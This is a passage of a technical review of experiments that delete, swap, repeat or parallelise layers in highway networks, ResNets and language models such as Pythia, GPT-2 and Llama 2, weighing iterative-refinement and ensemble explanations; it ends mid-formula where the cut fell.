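Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, closed the gates of one layer at a time in two trained networks. One classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other classified images from CIFAR-100. Each had a plain first layer followed by 49 highway layers. Before training, they had set the gates almost closed, at roughly 0.12 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-100, so every layer began by mostly copying its input. They wanted to know whether training had changed this or had left a network that was in effect much shallower.

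On MNIST, the error on the training images rose significantly when Srivastava and colleagues removed any one of the early layers, but removing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. About 60 per cent of the layers contributed nothing to the result. On CIFAR-100, removing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably worsened performance. They conclude that a highway network can learn to use all its layers on a complex problem and leaves many of them unused on a simple one.

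The gates and outputs support this reading. Most of the change in the vectors occurred in about the first 15 layers on MNIST and the first 40 on CIFAR-100, which is also where deletion did damage. Since the later MNIST layers were idle, removing them doesn't test whether layers share a representation or depend on their order. Each dataset had only one network, and the two networks' gates started at different values, so the difference between the networks may not be due to the datasets' difficulty alone.

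For any single image, only a few gates in the CIFAR-100 network were open, although most were active on average across images. Each layer copied most numbers unchanged and altered a few, and which ones it altered depended on the image. Veit and colleagues interpret highway gates' tendency to favour copying as a sign that these networks learn to use short paths. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, interpret the same selective copying as a sign that layers revise existing features.

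### Estimates of one set of features

Greff and colleagues point out a gap in the view that a residual network is an ensemble of shallow sub-networks. Each block would receive different inputs in different sub-networks, and the ensemble view does not explain how the block can work with all of them.

Greff and colleagues' explanation is that the inputs are all estimates of the same features. In their view, a new, more abstract set of features is computed by each stage (the group of blocks between two changes of dimensions), rather than by each layer, as deep learning is often described. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of the stage's features and the others refine it, so if the first block detects simple shapes, the others work on simple shapes too.

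To make this precise, let a_k be the value of a feature after block k, and let A be the value it is heading towards. Greff and colleagues require that

E[a_k − A] = 0,

where E is the average over input images. The estimate can be wrong for any particular image but must be right on average. If this holds for two neighbouring blocks, the average update between them must be zero, which they consider a reasonable assumption, especially with batch normalisation.

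They derive the highway formula from the same condition. Suppose the old value and the new value H(x) are both right on average and their errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average of the two then gives the new value a weight of

T = V_old / (V_old + V_new),

where V is the variance of each error. With variances of 1 for the old value and 3 for the new one, the gate should be 0.25, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.75.

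On this account, deleting a block gives the next block a noisier version of the features it normally receives, so the damage should be mild. Shuffling blocks within a stage should also be fairly harmless, because they all read and write the same features. Removing the first block of a stage should do more damage, because the remaining blocks then have no reasonable estimate to refine. Greff and colleagues add that a network could still learn to depend on a particular order of refinements.

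These predictions fit the 2016 deletion and reordering results, including the larger damage from downsampling blocks. However, the large updates of those blocks explain that damage just as well. The highway results fit less well. Greff and colleagues describe the drop in performance as minor whichever layer is removed, which is milder than Srivastava and colleagues' description of the first 40 layers on CIFAR-100.

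Greff and colleagues tested the condition directly on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For 5,000 validation images, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the estimation error after each block, averaging over the image grid and the features. The mean was close to zero in the first three stages, and the standard deviation fell from block to block in every stage. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, underestimated its features, and Greff and colleagues consider it a probable weak link in the architecture.

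This is weaker evidence for refinement than it looks. A is unknown, and the obvious substitute is the stage's final output. If we use that and ignore any nonlinearity after the addition, the error after block k is minus the sum of the updates still to come. Fewer updates remain after each block, so the error's standard deviation will usually fall even if the blocks do unrelated things.

A mean difference of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning, either. Suppose a number is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats after one block, and +1 for indoor scenes and −1 for outdoor ones after the next. If half the images show dogs and half are indoors, the mean difference is zero, even though the feature now represents something different.

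Pictures of what a feature responds to are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce an example from Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), who followed one filter through the three blocks of a ResNet's first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were six shiny reflections and three light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The filter still responded to the same kind of image, but more selectively. Greff and colleagues report similar behaviour in other stages, but a few pictures aren't enough to show how common it is.

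Greff and colleagues also trained the 50-layer ResNet without batch normalisation, which might help refinement by keeping the average update at zero. Without it, the training error was lower, but the validation error, measured as how often the right category was missing from the network's top five, rose from 7.17 to 9.40 per cent. They attribute this to overfitting and say that a bias towards refinement does not easily explain the benefit of normalisation.

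### Updates and the gradient of the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement by its effect on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let L(h) be the loss that results from passing a vector h to the final classifier, and let F(h) be a block's update. If the update is small, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h).

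Here ∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot product is negative if the update points at least partly the other way. Repeating this step for every block from i onwards gives

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∇L(h_j).

Training lowers the left side, so it tends to make the dot products on the right negative. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the features of one image instead of the network's weights.

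Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet. The cosine is −1 when the update points exactly against the gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The average was negative for all blocks, more strongly so in later ones, and was about −0.1 for the last block of a 110-layer network.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeats the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. This is still far more than chance would produce, since only 5 per cent of random pairs of vectors of the same length (8,388,608 numbers, covering a whole text sequence) had a cosine below −0.0006.

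The alignment is therefore real but accounts for very little of the update. The share of the update's squared length that lies along the gradient equals the squared cosine, which is 1 per cent for a cosine of −0.1 and 0.25 per cent for −0.05. The rest could include new features that later layers need.

Whether a negative cosine is evidence of a shared representation depends on how the gradient reaches the block. In the last stage of a ResNet, the classifier can take each block's output directly, and Jastrzębski and colleagues used it this way to track the alignment during training. A negative cosine then means that the block's update lies partly along directions the classifier already uses, which is some evidence of a shared representation. They also found that accuracy rose gradually as they moved the classifier from one block to the next. In earlier stages, the vectors are the wrong size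 for the classifier, so the gradient has to pass back through the later blocks. A negative cosine there means only that the update helps those blocks reduce the loss, which would also be true of a step in a sequential chain.

### Early and late blocks

Two of the four ResNets were a standard 110-layer network and a wide network with 12 blocks, both of which used learned convolutions to change dimensions between stages. Jastrzębski and colleagues designed the other two for comparison. One had ten blocks and kept the same dimensions throughout. The other had 30 blocks in three groups, with average pooling after each group to shrink the image grid without learned weights.

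In the two networks without learned convolutions between stages, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as their input vector. Deleting these blocks, especially the first, severely damaged performance, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect. The standard and wide networks showed milder versions of both patterns. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the learned convolutions produce much of the new representation, and that early blocks have to produce it in networks without them.

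This modifies Greff and colleagues' account, since a network can evidently build a new representation without changing dimensions. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks mostly build representations and later ones mostly refine them. The deletions alone can't establish that the later blocks mostly refine representations, because those blocks also made small updates.

Their results for the last five blocks of the 110-layer network fit refinement better. They selected borderline images, for which a change of less than 10 per cent in probability would switch the answer between right and wrong. The next block corrected many of these but somewhat raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly. Late blocks therefore seem to settle close decisions, at least on this task.

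### Repeating a block and sharing weights

If late blocks all refine the same features, one block applied repeatedly should be able to refine them too. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. This made the activations explode, so they scaled down the block's output. The training loss then fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the test loss rose. On average, 51 test images were borderline, and accuracy on them rose from 43 to 53 per cent, a gain of about five images.

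The need for scaling counts against a strict version of refinement. A block that corrected the remaining error would make smaller updates as the estimate improved and stop once it was right, but this block kept changing the estimate. Because every original block still ran, the experiment was also a milder test than that of Sun and colleagues, who later repeated one middle layer of Llama 2 in place of its neighbours.

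Sharing weights during training is a different test, because the network can adapt to it. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) observe that a ResNet with the same weights in every layer is equivalent to a shallow recurrent network, which applies one function repeatedly. They report that such a network has far fewer parameters than the corresponding ResNet and performs about as well.

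Jastrzębski and colleagues made all the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of a 110-layer ResNet share weights. Activations and gradients exploded at the start of training, and the network did worse on validation images than a 38-layer ResNet with about as many parameters. They note that Liao and Poggio had compared shared networks with shallower ordinary ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each step its own batch normalisation and starting with a small scale for the updates. The table shows test errors after these changes.

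| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, separate weights | about 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared weights | about 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared weights | about 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | about 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

Repeating shared blocks gave at most a small gain over the 38-layer network, and the 110-layer network with separate weights did better on both datasets. Part of that advantage may come from having three times as many parameters. The results suggest that a network can do much of its computation by repeating one function, but not that the separately trained blocks had all learned that function.

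Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations*, pushed ResNets further towards refinement. They added one training constraint to make the blocks more alike and another to make repeated application converge. Both worked as intended, but neither improved generalisation on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a set of partly hidden digits.

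### Separating refinement from an ensemble

The ensemble and refinement accounts both predict mild damage from single deletions and a gradual rise in accuracy with depth. They differ most clearly on what later blocks do after a deletion. Suppose the correct value is 10, and three blocks add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to bring a value from 0 to 8.75. If the updates are independent votes, deleting the second block leaves the other two updates unchanged, and the result is 6.25. If each block instead moves the value halfway to 10, the third block starts from 5 and adds 2.5, giving 7.5. Refinement therefore predicts that later updates will change to make up part of the loss.

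The highway and ResNet experiments recorded final error or accuracy after a deletion, but none measured the updates made by later layers. Deleting a small update can have a similar effect on the final result to causing a larger loss that later layers partly repair, so these experiments don't separate the two accounts. Sequential dependence is also possible under refinement, because a block that corrects an estimate needs that estimate as input.

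In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish three accounts of what a language model's layers do: build successively higher abstractions, follow a smooth path in small steps, or each approximate the same transformation with a different error that averages out. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers changed the direction of the residual stream by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Across Pythia models, this angle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that each layer builds a new level of abstraction.

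To distinguish a smooth path from averaging, they trained small residual networks to imitate a much deeper "teacher" network. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its computation followed a smooth path, and the depth-related part of the student's loss eventually fell as 1/depth³. When each layer had independent random weights, that part fell as about 1/depth. For language models, they fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla models of different sizes and found a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the exponent of 1 in the random-weight case. Updates from neighbouring layers in Pythia also had little correlation, although steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions.

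Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging is the likely explanation, but say they cannot rule out other mechanisms. The exponent alone is not enough to establish this, since students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 before training had converged. The weak correlation is better evidence against a smooth path, but it is compatible with the kind of refinement Jastrzębski and colleagues describe, because two updates that each have a cosine of −0.1 with the same gradient, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of only 0.01 with each other.

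Averaging is also hard to distinguish from Greff and colleagues' account. By their gate formula, the best way to combine equally accurate, independent estimates is to give the kth one a weight of 1/k, which produces a simple running average. The updates shrink with depth, and the variance of the error falls as 1/k. Liu and colleagues' results therefore count against refinement along a smooth path but are consistent with refinement by combining noisy estimates.

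They also allow for groups of layers with different jobs, with averaging inside each group. They gave Pythia-12B a prompt about the Space Needle, corrupted the landmark's name, and restored one internal vector at a time to see which ones recovered the answer "Seattle". The vectors that did formed an earlier group and a later one. Such groups would resemble Greff and colleagues' stages, but no change of dimensions would mark the boundaries between them.

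## Deleting and swapping single layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers of a language model in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. As far as they knew, they were the first to repeat Veit and colleagues' deletion experiment on a transformer. They removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, and measured the prediction loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer caused what they call a nearly imperceptible increase in perplexity.

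That description refers to a chart that also includes the first layer, where the loss was far higher, so a modest increase at other layers could look like no change. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much the individual predictions changed. Lad and colleagues measured that too, and they swapped layers as well as deleting them.

### Experiments on five model families

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer and swapped each pair of adjacent layers in 16 language models. The models had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. There were four GPT-2 models, four Pythia, three Microsoft Phi, two Llama 3.2 and three Qwen 2.5.

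In their main comparison, Lad and colleagues report KL divergence and agreement of the top prediction for the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, averaged across a million tokens from random sequences in the Pile. They also ran all 16 models on standard tests, using HellaSwag and ARC-Easy for multiple-choice questions and LAMBADA for predicting the last word of a passage. These scores followed a similar pattern to the KL divergence. However, they caption both sets of test charts as swaps, so it is unclear which set shows the deletions.

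They chose zero ablation over mean ablation to keep each deletion consistent with the matching swap. Mean ablation would leave a constant vector in the deleted layer's place.

Deleting a layer by setting its output to zero may exaggerate the benefit of swapping. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network can rely on the average of its updates as a fixed offset, and that zeroing activations can produce states that never occurred in training. For this reason, when they removed single directions from the residual stream, they replaced them with their average values. A swapped layer still runs, so it probably still adds something close to its usual average. Part of its advantage over a deleted layer could come from that constant, which carries no information about the text. Testing mean ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its average, alongside swapping and deletion would show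 how large that part is.

### Damage at different depths

Lad and colleagues say in their summary that the models retain 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-prediction accuracy. They don't specify which layers this range covers. It can't include the first layer, where both interventions were catastrophic in every model, or the last layer in models where moving it was almost as harmful. At best, it describes the layers in between. "Accuracy" here probably means agreement with the original model, since that is what they plot.

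At 95 per cent agreement, the altered model's top prediction still differs from the original's at one position in 20. If the disagreements were independent, a model with this score would match the original at 20 positions in a row about 36 per cent of the time, and a model with 72 per cent agreement would do so about once in 700 attempts. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

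Deleting or swapping the first layer gave predictions with very high entropy, meaning the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that gives each token its starting vector. Without it, later layers receive vectors unlike those in training. Lad and colleagues also describe the first layer as a function of the current token only. This is roughly true of its input, but its attention can already bring in information from other tokens.

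The swap of layers 1 and 2 could have failed because layer 2 depends on what layer 1 writes, or because layer 1 works badly on a vector that layer 2 has already changed. The second explanation is plausible in GPT-2 Medium, because Garcia estimates that its first layer is very sensitive to changes in its input. Deleting layer 1 is also catastrophic, so at least one later layer depends on its update, but that layer isn't necessarily layer 2.

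At the other end, swapping the last two layers had a similarly catastrophic effect in some models, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Pythia 6.9B can do without its last layer. Deleting the last layer ends the residual stream one layer early, whereas swapping makes the second-to-last layer run on a vector that already contains the last layer's update, with no later layer to offset what it adds. A swap can therefore do more harm than a deletion if the last update is large.

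In an earlier version of the paper, Lad and colleagues speculated that order matters in the first and last layers because those layers make large changes. The feed-forward outputs grow with depth and peak in the final layers in all 16 models. But GPT-2 is one of those models and tolerates the last swap, so size can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity of the late layers may be more important. Garcia's estimates of sensitivity rise sharply at the end of Pythia-410M but stay low in layers 14 to 20 of GPT-2 Medium.

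### GPT-2's greater tolerance

Lad and colleagues describe GPT-2 models as more redundant than Pythia models and suggest two reasons. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. GPT-2 XL also has 48 layers, twice as many as the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B, so each layer can make a smaller change.

The number of layers probably affects how well the middle of the model tolerates these changes, because smaller updates make deletions milder and swaps milder still. But it doesn't explain the difference at the end of the model. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, fewer than any of the Pythia models, and Lad and colleagues make no exception for it when they say that GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions after the last swap.

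There is little evidence for the dropout explanation. Veit and colleagues found that training an image network with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks, made it only slightly more tolerant of deletion. Dropout is even less like layer deletion, because it removes individual numbers. The image-network result may not carry over to language models, but it gives no reason to expect dropout to have a large effect.

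GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture. A GPT-2 layer runs its attention part before its feed-forward part, while a Pythia layer runs both on the same input. GPT-2, unlike Pythia, uses the same weights to embed tokens and to produce its final output. Lad and colleagues say they have not identified which of the differences in training, architecture and depth is responsible. Researchers could find out by training one architecture at several depths, with and without dropout, and repeating the interventions on each model.

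### Whether the middle layers commute

Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, as in an earlier result in vision transformers. Small updates alone can produce this difference, as the first-order algebra showed, so it is weak evidence for Lad and colleagues' suggestion that some operations commute.

In a more direct test in their appendix, they swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and recorded the output of each attention and feed-forward part. They then compared the directions of these outputs in three ways.

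| Measure | Outputs compared |
|---|---|
| Self-similarity | A component's output after the swap and its own output in the intact model |
| Index similarity | A component's output after the swap and the usual output of the component whose place it took |
| Adjacent similarity | The outputs of neighbouring components in the intact model |

Self-similarity was high overall, although it fell for the attention heads (units that work side by side in a layer's attention part) in the second half of Pythia. If two layers produced exactly the same vectors after a swap as before, they would commute, because the sum would not change. But highly similar vectors can still differ considerably. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.95 differ by about 32 per cent of that length, and the cosine ignores any change in length.

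Lad and colleagues moved layers one place earlier and compared their outputs with the usual ones. In the earlier middle layers, the output of a moved layer's feed-forward part was more like the usual output of the one it replaced (index similarity) than like its own usual output (self-similarity). Lad and colleagues see this as evidence of iterative inference, in which neighbouring layers have overlapping roles. It is also evidence that a layer's output depends on which layers have already run.

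Layers like these can still commute. Suppose an estimate has an error of 4 in one coordinate and 2 in another, and each of two identical layers removes the largest remaining error. Whichever layer runs first removes the error of 4, and the other removes the error of 2. Swapping the layers doesn't change the result, but what each one does depends entirely on whether the other has already run. Index similarity would be 1 and self-similarity would be 0.

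In the feed-forward parts of both models, self-similarity stayed high throughout, but the other two measures fell towards zero about halfway through. The later feed-forward parts produce much the same output in either position, and that output has little in common with their neighbours' output. They resemble the independent pair in the earlier three-number example.

Swapping neighbouring layers may therefore have mild effects for different reasons at different depths. In the earlier middle layers, two neighbours can partly perform each other's function, which requires a shared representation. In the later middle layers, they may interact very little, which does not require one. This interpretation is tentative because only two models were tested this way, and attention behaved differently in each. Comparing the residual stream immediately after the two layers, in both orders, would test whether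 they commute without relying on separate cosines.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine the interventions with other measurements to propose that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Effect of deletion and swapping | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Catastrophic at the first layer | Attention to nearby tokens |
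| 2. Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Mild | Probes for word meaning |
| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Mild | Prediction neurons and falling entropy |
| 4. Residual sharpening | Remove unneeded features and settle the probabilities | Catastrophic for the last swap in some models | Suppression neurons and large feed-forward outputs |

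Deletion and swapping distinguish the ends of a model from its middle. They don't distinguish feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because deleting or swapping layers in either stage does little damage. They also don't show that the first stage spans several layers. In Pythia 6.9B, any single layer after the first could be deleted without catastrophic damage, so the catastrophic effect of deleting the first supports a special role for only one layer. The other boundaries between stages depend on other evidence.

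To study detokenization, Lad and colleagues measured how strongly each token attends to the 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens before it. Heads in early layers concentrated on nearby tokens more than heads in later layers did. They also made two sets of 16-token sequences. In one set, the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "refurbishments". In one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the word's last token attended most strongly to its first token, which did not happen in the other set. So at least one early head seems to join the parts of words, but the measurement doesn't show that the model would fail without it.

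For feature engineering, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's vectors as input, to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, as with "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The effect was small, since the accuracies in their charts range only from about 52 to 64 per cent and guessing would give 50. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

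Lad and colleagues draw the boundary with prediction ensembling partly from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get a next-token prediction. The entropy of these predictions stayed high through the first half of the layers and then fell steadily, which they interpret as the model starting to form a prediction. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens can fail when earlier layers represent features differently from the last one. Learning a correction for each layer gave predictions with much lower perplexity. The high entropy in the first half may therefore partly reflect this difference in representation, and not only the absence of a prediction.

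The other evidence for this stage is a count of neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward part. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's final output matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons strongly promote a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly demote a small set. In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint. Their share peaked about 85 per cent of the way through the model, close to where the intermediate prediction approached the final one fastest.

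Lad and colleagues tested whether such neurons work together by training probes to predict, from 24 tokens of context, whether a token ends in "-ing". Probes that used several prediction neurons did better than probes that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but it is only weak evidence of an ensemble, because a classifier usually does better with more inputs. The test also doesn't establish that the model combines the neurons as the probes do, and an ensemble of neurons isn't necessarily an ensemble of layers.

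In the last tenth of a model, prediction neurons became less common while suppression neurons continued to increase. This change and the large feed-forward outputs are the main evidence for residual sharpening. In some Pythia models, however, entropy rose in the final layers, so those layers made the prediction less confident instead of sharpening it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) renamed the stage "residual calibration" when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They also called the four stages a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract had called them a framework.

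Lad and colleagues also repeated runs of three or five consecutive layers, starting at different depths, and plotted the entropy of the final output for all five families. If the stages have different jobs, repeating layers from different stages should affect the output differently. A change in entropy with depth would fit the four stages, but it would also fit a gradual change in what layers do, without distinct boundaries. Entropy is also a poor measure of whether the extra computation is useful, because a model can become more confident in a wrong answer. Lad and colleagues tested correctness with HellaSwag, but only on Qwen models with five repeated layers, so those results cover one task and one family.

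### Order within and between stages

The four-stage hypothesis implies sequential dependence, because a model must build features before it can turn them into predictions. Mild damage from swapping neighbouring layers is compatible with this. In a 24-layer model, only 23 of the 276 pairs of layers are neighbours, and swapping each of those pairs in turn doesn't test whether layer 20 could run before layer 5.

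A six-layer network illustrates the difference. Its residual stream has three coordinates (a, b, c) and starts at (1, 0, 0). Layers 1 to 3 each add a/3 to b, and layers 4 to 6 each add b/3 to c. The output depends only on c.

| Change | Final value of c |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Swap two neighbours within either group | 1 |
| Swap layers 3 and 4 | 0.89 |
| Delete layer 3 | 0.67 |
| Run layers 4 to 6 before layers 1 to 3 | 0 |

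The second group of layers depends completely on the first, but most swaps of neighbouring layers are harmless, and the swap across the boundary between the groups does a third as much damage as the matching deletion. Layers 3 and 4 do not commute, but when they are swapped, the input to layer 4 still contains two thirds of b, and the inputs to layers 5 and 6 contain all of it.

The boundary becomes harder to detect in deeper networks. If each group has ten layers and each layer adds a tenth, swapping the two layers at the boundary lowers c by only 0.01. A model could therefore have a strict order of stages even if swapping any two neighbouring middle layers did no noticeable harm. The dependence on order would become visible only when many layers run out of order at once, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

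## Skipping, reversing and parallelising the middle layers of Llama 2

Sun and colleagues altered long runs of layers in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, without retraining the models. At the extreme, they ran 31 of a model's 32 layers side by side on the same input. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged. If the painters understand the canvas in the same way, the picture may survive when some of them are absent or change places.

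They conclude that Llama 2's middle layers share a representation but perform different functions, and that their order matters more for mathematics and reasoning than for other tasks. They base each conclusion on a different intervention.

### Models and scores

Most of the experiments used the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. For some comparisons of scale, Sun and colleagues also used the versions with 13 billion parameters (40 layers) and 70 billion (80 layers). They also tested BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model with 340 million parameters that encodes a whole text for tasks such as classification rather than generating text token by token. They used Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B as checks.

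They tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks. ARC consists of science exam questions, HellaSwag asks which of four continuations fits a passage, and WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, for which the model has to write out a solution. LAMBADA tests word prediction, and the researchers measured it by perplexity. They rescaled each result as

normalised score = (altered model − guessing) / (intact model − guessing).

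If the intact model scored 75 per cent on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25, an altered model with 50 per cent would have a normalised score of 0.5.

The comparison between interventions uses the median score over five benchmarks. This is the third-highest score, so two benchmarks could drop to zero without affecting it if the other three held up. The median can therefore decline gradually even if the mathematics score collapses.

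For BERT, the researchers averaged the raw scores on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard GLUE evaluation includes fine-tuning, which is further training on each task, so BERT could adapt to its new arrangement of layers. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence than Llama 2's of how the original layers depended on each other. In an appendix, they kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only an added output layer.

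### Execution order and damage

The table shows each intervention applied to layers 3 to 5 of a seven-layer stack. The last column ranks the interventions on Llama 2 from least to most damaging.

| Variant | Layers that run, in order | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Looped parallel | 1, 2, then 3, 4 and 5 on the same input with their outputs averaged, three times over, then 6, 7 | 1 |
| Random order (one example) | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7 | 2 |
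| Reverse order | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6, 7 | 3 |
| Parallel | 1, 2, then 3, 4 and 5 on the same input with their outputs averaged, then 6, 7 | 4 |
| Skip | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Repeat the centre layer | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Adjacent switch | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7 | not ranked |

Sun and colleagues derived the ranking from curves of the median score against the number of affected layers. For random order, they averaged ten shuffles. Repeating the centre layer was by far the worst variant and soon reduced Llama 2's score to the level of random guessing. Looped parallel was the best variant for BERT as well. The ranking excludes the adjacent switch because it affects only two layers at a time.

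The affected layers always formed a window around the centre of the model. Widening the window added layers at both ends, so experiments that altered more layers also altered layers closer to the first and last ones, which are the most sensitive. The curves therefore combine the effect of altering more layers with the effect of altering more sensitive ones.

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing every stretch of consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B. They measured perplexity on RedPajama, a public text collection, and reported the following examples.

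| Intervention | Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 |
| Random order | 15 to 25 | 9.1 |
| Parallel, with all updates added | 17 to 27 | 9.3 |
| Neighbouring pairs in parallel, with both updates added | 4 to 29 | 9.1 |

Calvo González and colleagues call the effect of shuffling surprisingly low, but the rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about a third. They also found that removing stretches of layers soon did significant damage, and that merging layers by averaging their weights was no better than removing them.

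### Skipping layers and the case for a shared space

Sun and colleagues first skipped single layers and swapped adjacent ones in Llama 2 7B, and measured the effect on LAMBADA. The model tolerated both changes except at the first and last few layers, much like the models Lad and colleagues tested. Skipping longer runs of middle layers reduced performance gradually, and the curves for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were similar when plotted against the percentage of layers skipped.

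They then measured the average cosine similarity between the model's hidden states (the contents of the residual stream after each layer). The middle layers had similar hidden states even when they were far apart. In Llama 2 7B, the state after the fourth layer from the bottom was highly similar to the state after the fourth from the top. The layers of the 13-billion-parameter model formed about four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last one or two.

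They infer from this that the beginning, middle and end of the model may each have their own representation space. They acknowledge that a high cosine similarity only suggests a shared space, but find it more convincing that, in the 7-billion-parameter model, the boundaries between the groups fall where skipping starts to do serious damage.

But both results could occur because the updates are small. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CQIL*, found the same similarity between neighbouring layers' inputs in first-generation LLaMA models. They think the inputs are similar because each new update is small compared with the running total, much as De and Smith calculated for image networks. Small updates would also make skipping layers have only a mild effect.

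For example, suppose a stream has length 1 and ten layers each add a vector of length 0.2, at right angles to the original stream and to every other update. The hidden states before and after the ten layers still have a cosine of 0.85, even though no two layers write in the same direction. We would expect matching boundaries if updates are large at the ends of the model and small in the middle, whether or not the middle layers share a code.

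The reordering results are better evidence. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them, so the displaced layers still made useful updates, as they did when neighbouring layers were swapped. They did so even though, in a reversed run, a layer's input already includes updates from layers that normally come later and lacks those from its usual predecessors. Constant offsets may again explain part of the advantage over skipping.

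### Repeating the centre layer

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions, even if they share a representation. When they replaced each of these layers with a copy of the centre layer, the model performed much worse than when they skipped the layers altogether.

The result rules out layers that are exact copies of one another, since replacing a layer with an identical one would change nothing. It doesn't establish how different the layers are, partly because repeating one layer can make the total update too long. If 15 layers each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the total has a length of √15, or about 3.9. If one layer adds the same vector 15 times, the total has a length of 15. Liu and colleagues found that updates from neighbouring layers in Pythia have little correlation, so repetition could have a similar effect in a real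 model.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues examined the hidden states of Llama 2 7B with five layers altered. Similarities between the hidden states followed the same trend as in the intact model when the layers were skipped, but when the centre layer was repeated, the hidden states drifted apart and their variance became very large in the last two layers. They conclude that repetition pushes the hidden states out of the shared representation space, and compare it to a painter who keeps adding wheels to the same canvas.

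This explanation weakens their inference that the layers perform different functions, because repeating one layer would also do heavy damage if all the layers did the same job imperfectly. Imagine that each layer moves the stream one unit towards the right answer but also adds an error of length 3 in its own random direction. After 15 different layers, the stream has moved 15 units and the errors have partly cancelled, leaving a total error of about 12. Repeating one layer 15 times moves the stream just as far, but the errors add up to 45. The averaging account of Liu and colleagues, in which all the layers approximate one function, would therefore also predict heavy damage from repetition.

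Later experiments on repeated layers support the idea that overshooting is a large part of the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, ran a block of middle layers several times in models that had not been trained for it. If F(x) is the total update of the block, running it K times in the ordinary way adds roughly K full updates. This usually made the models worse. The researchers instead used steps of

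x_next = x + F(x)/K,

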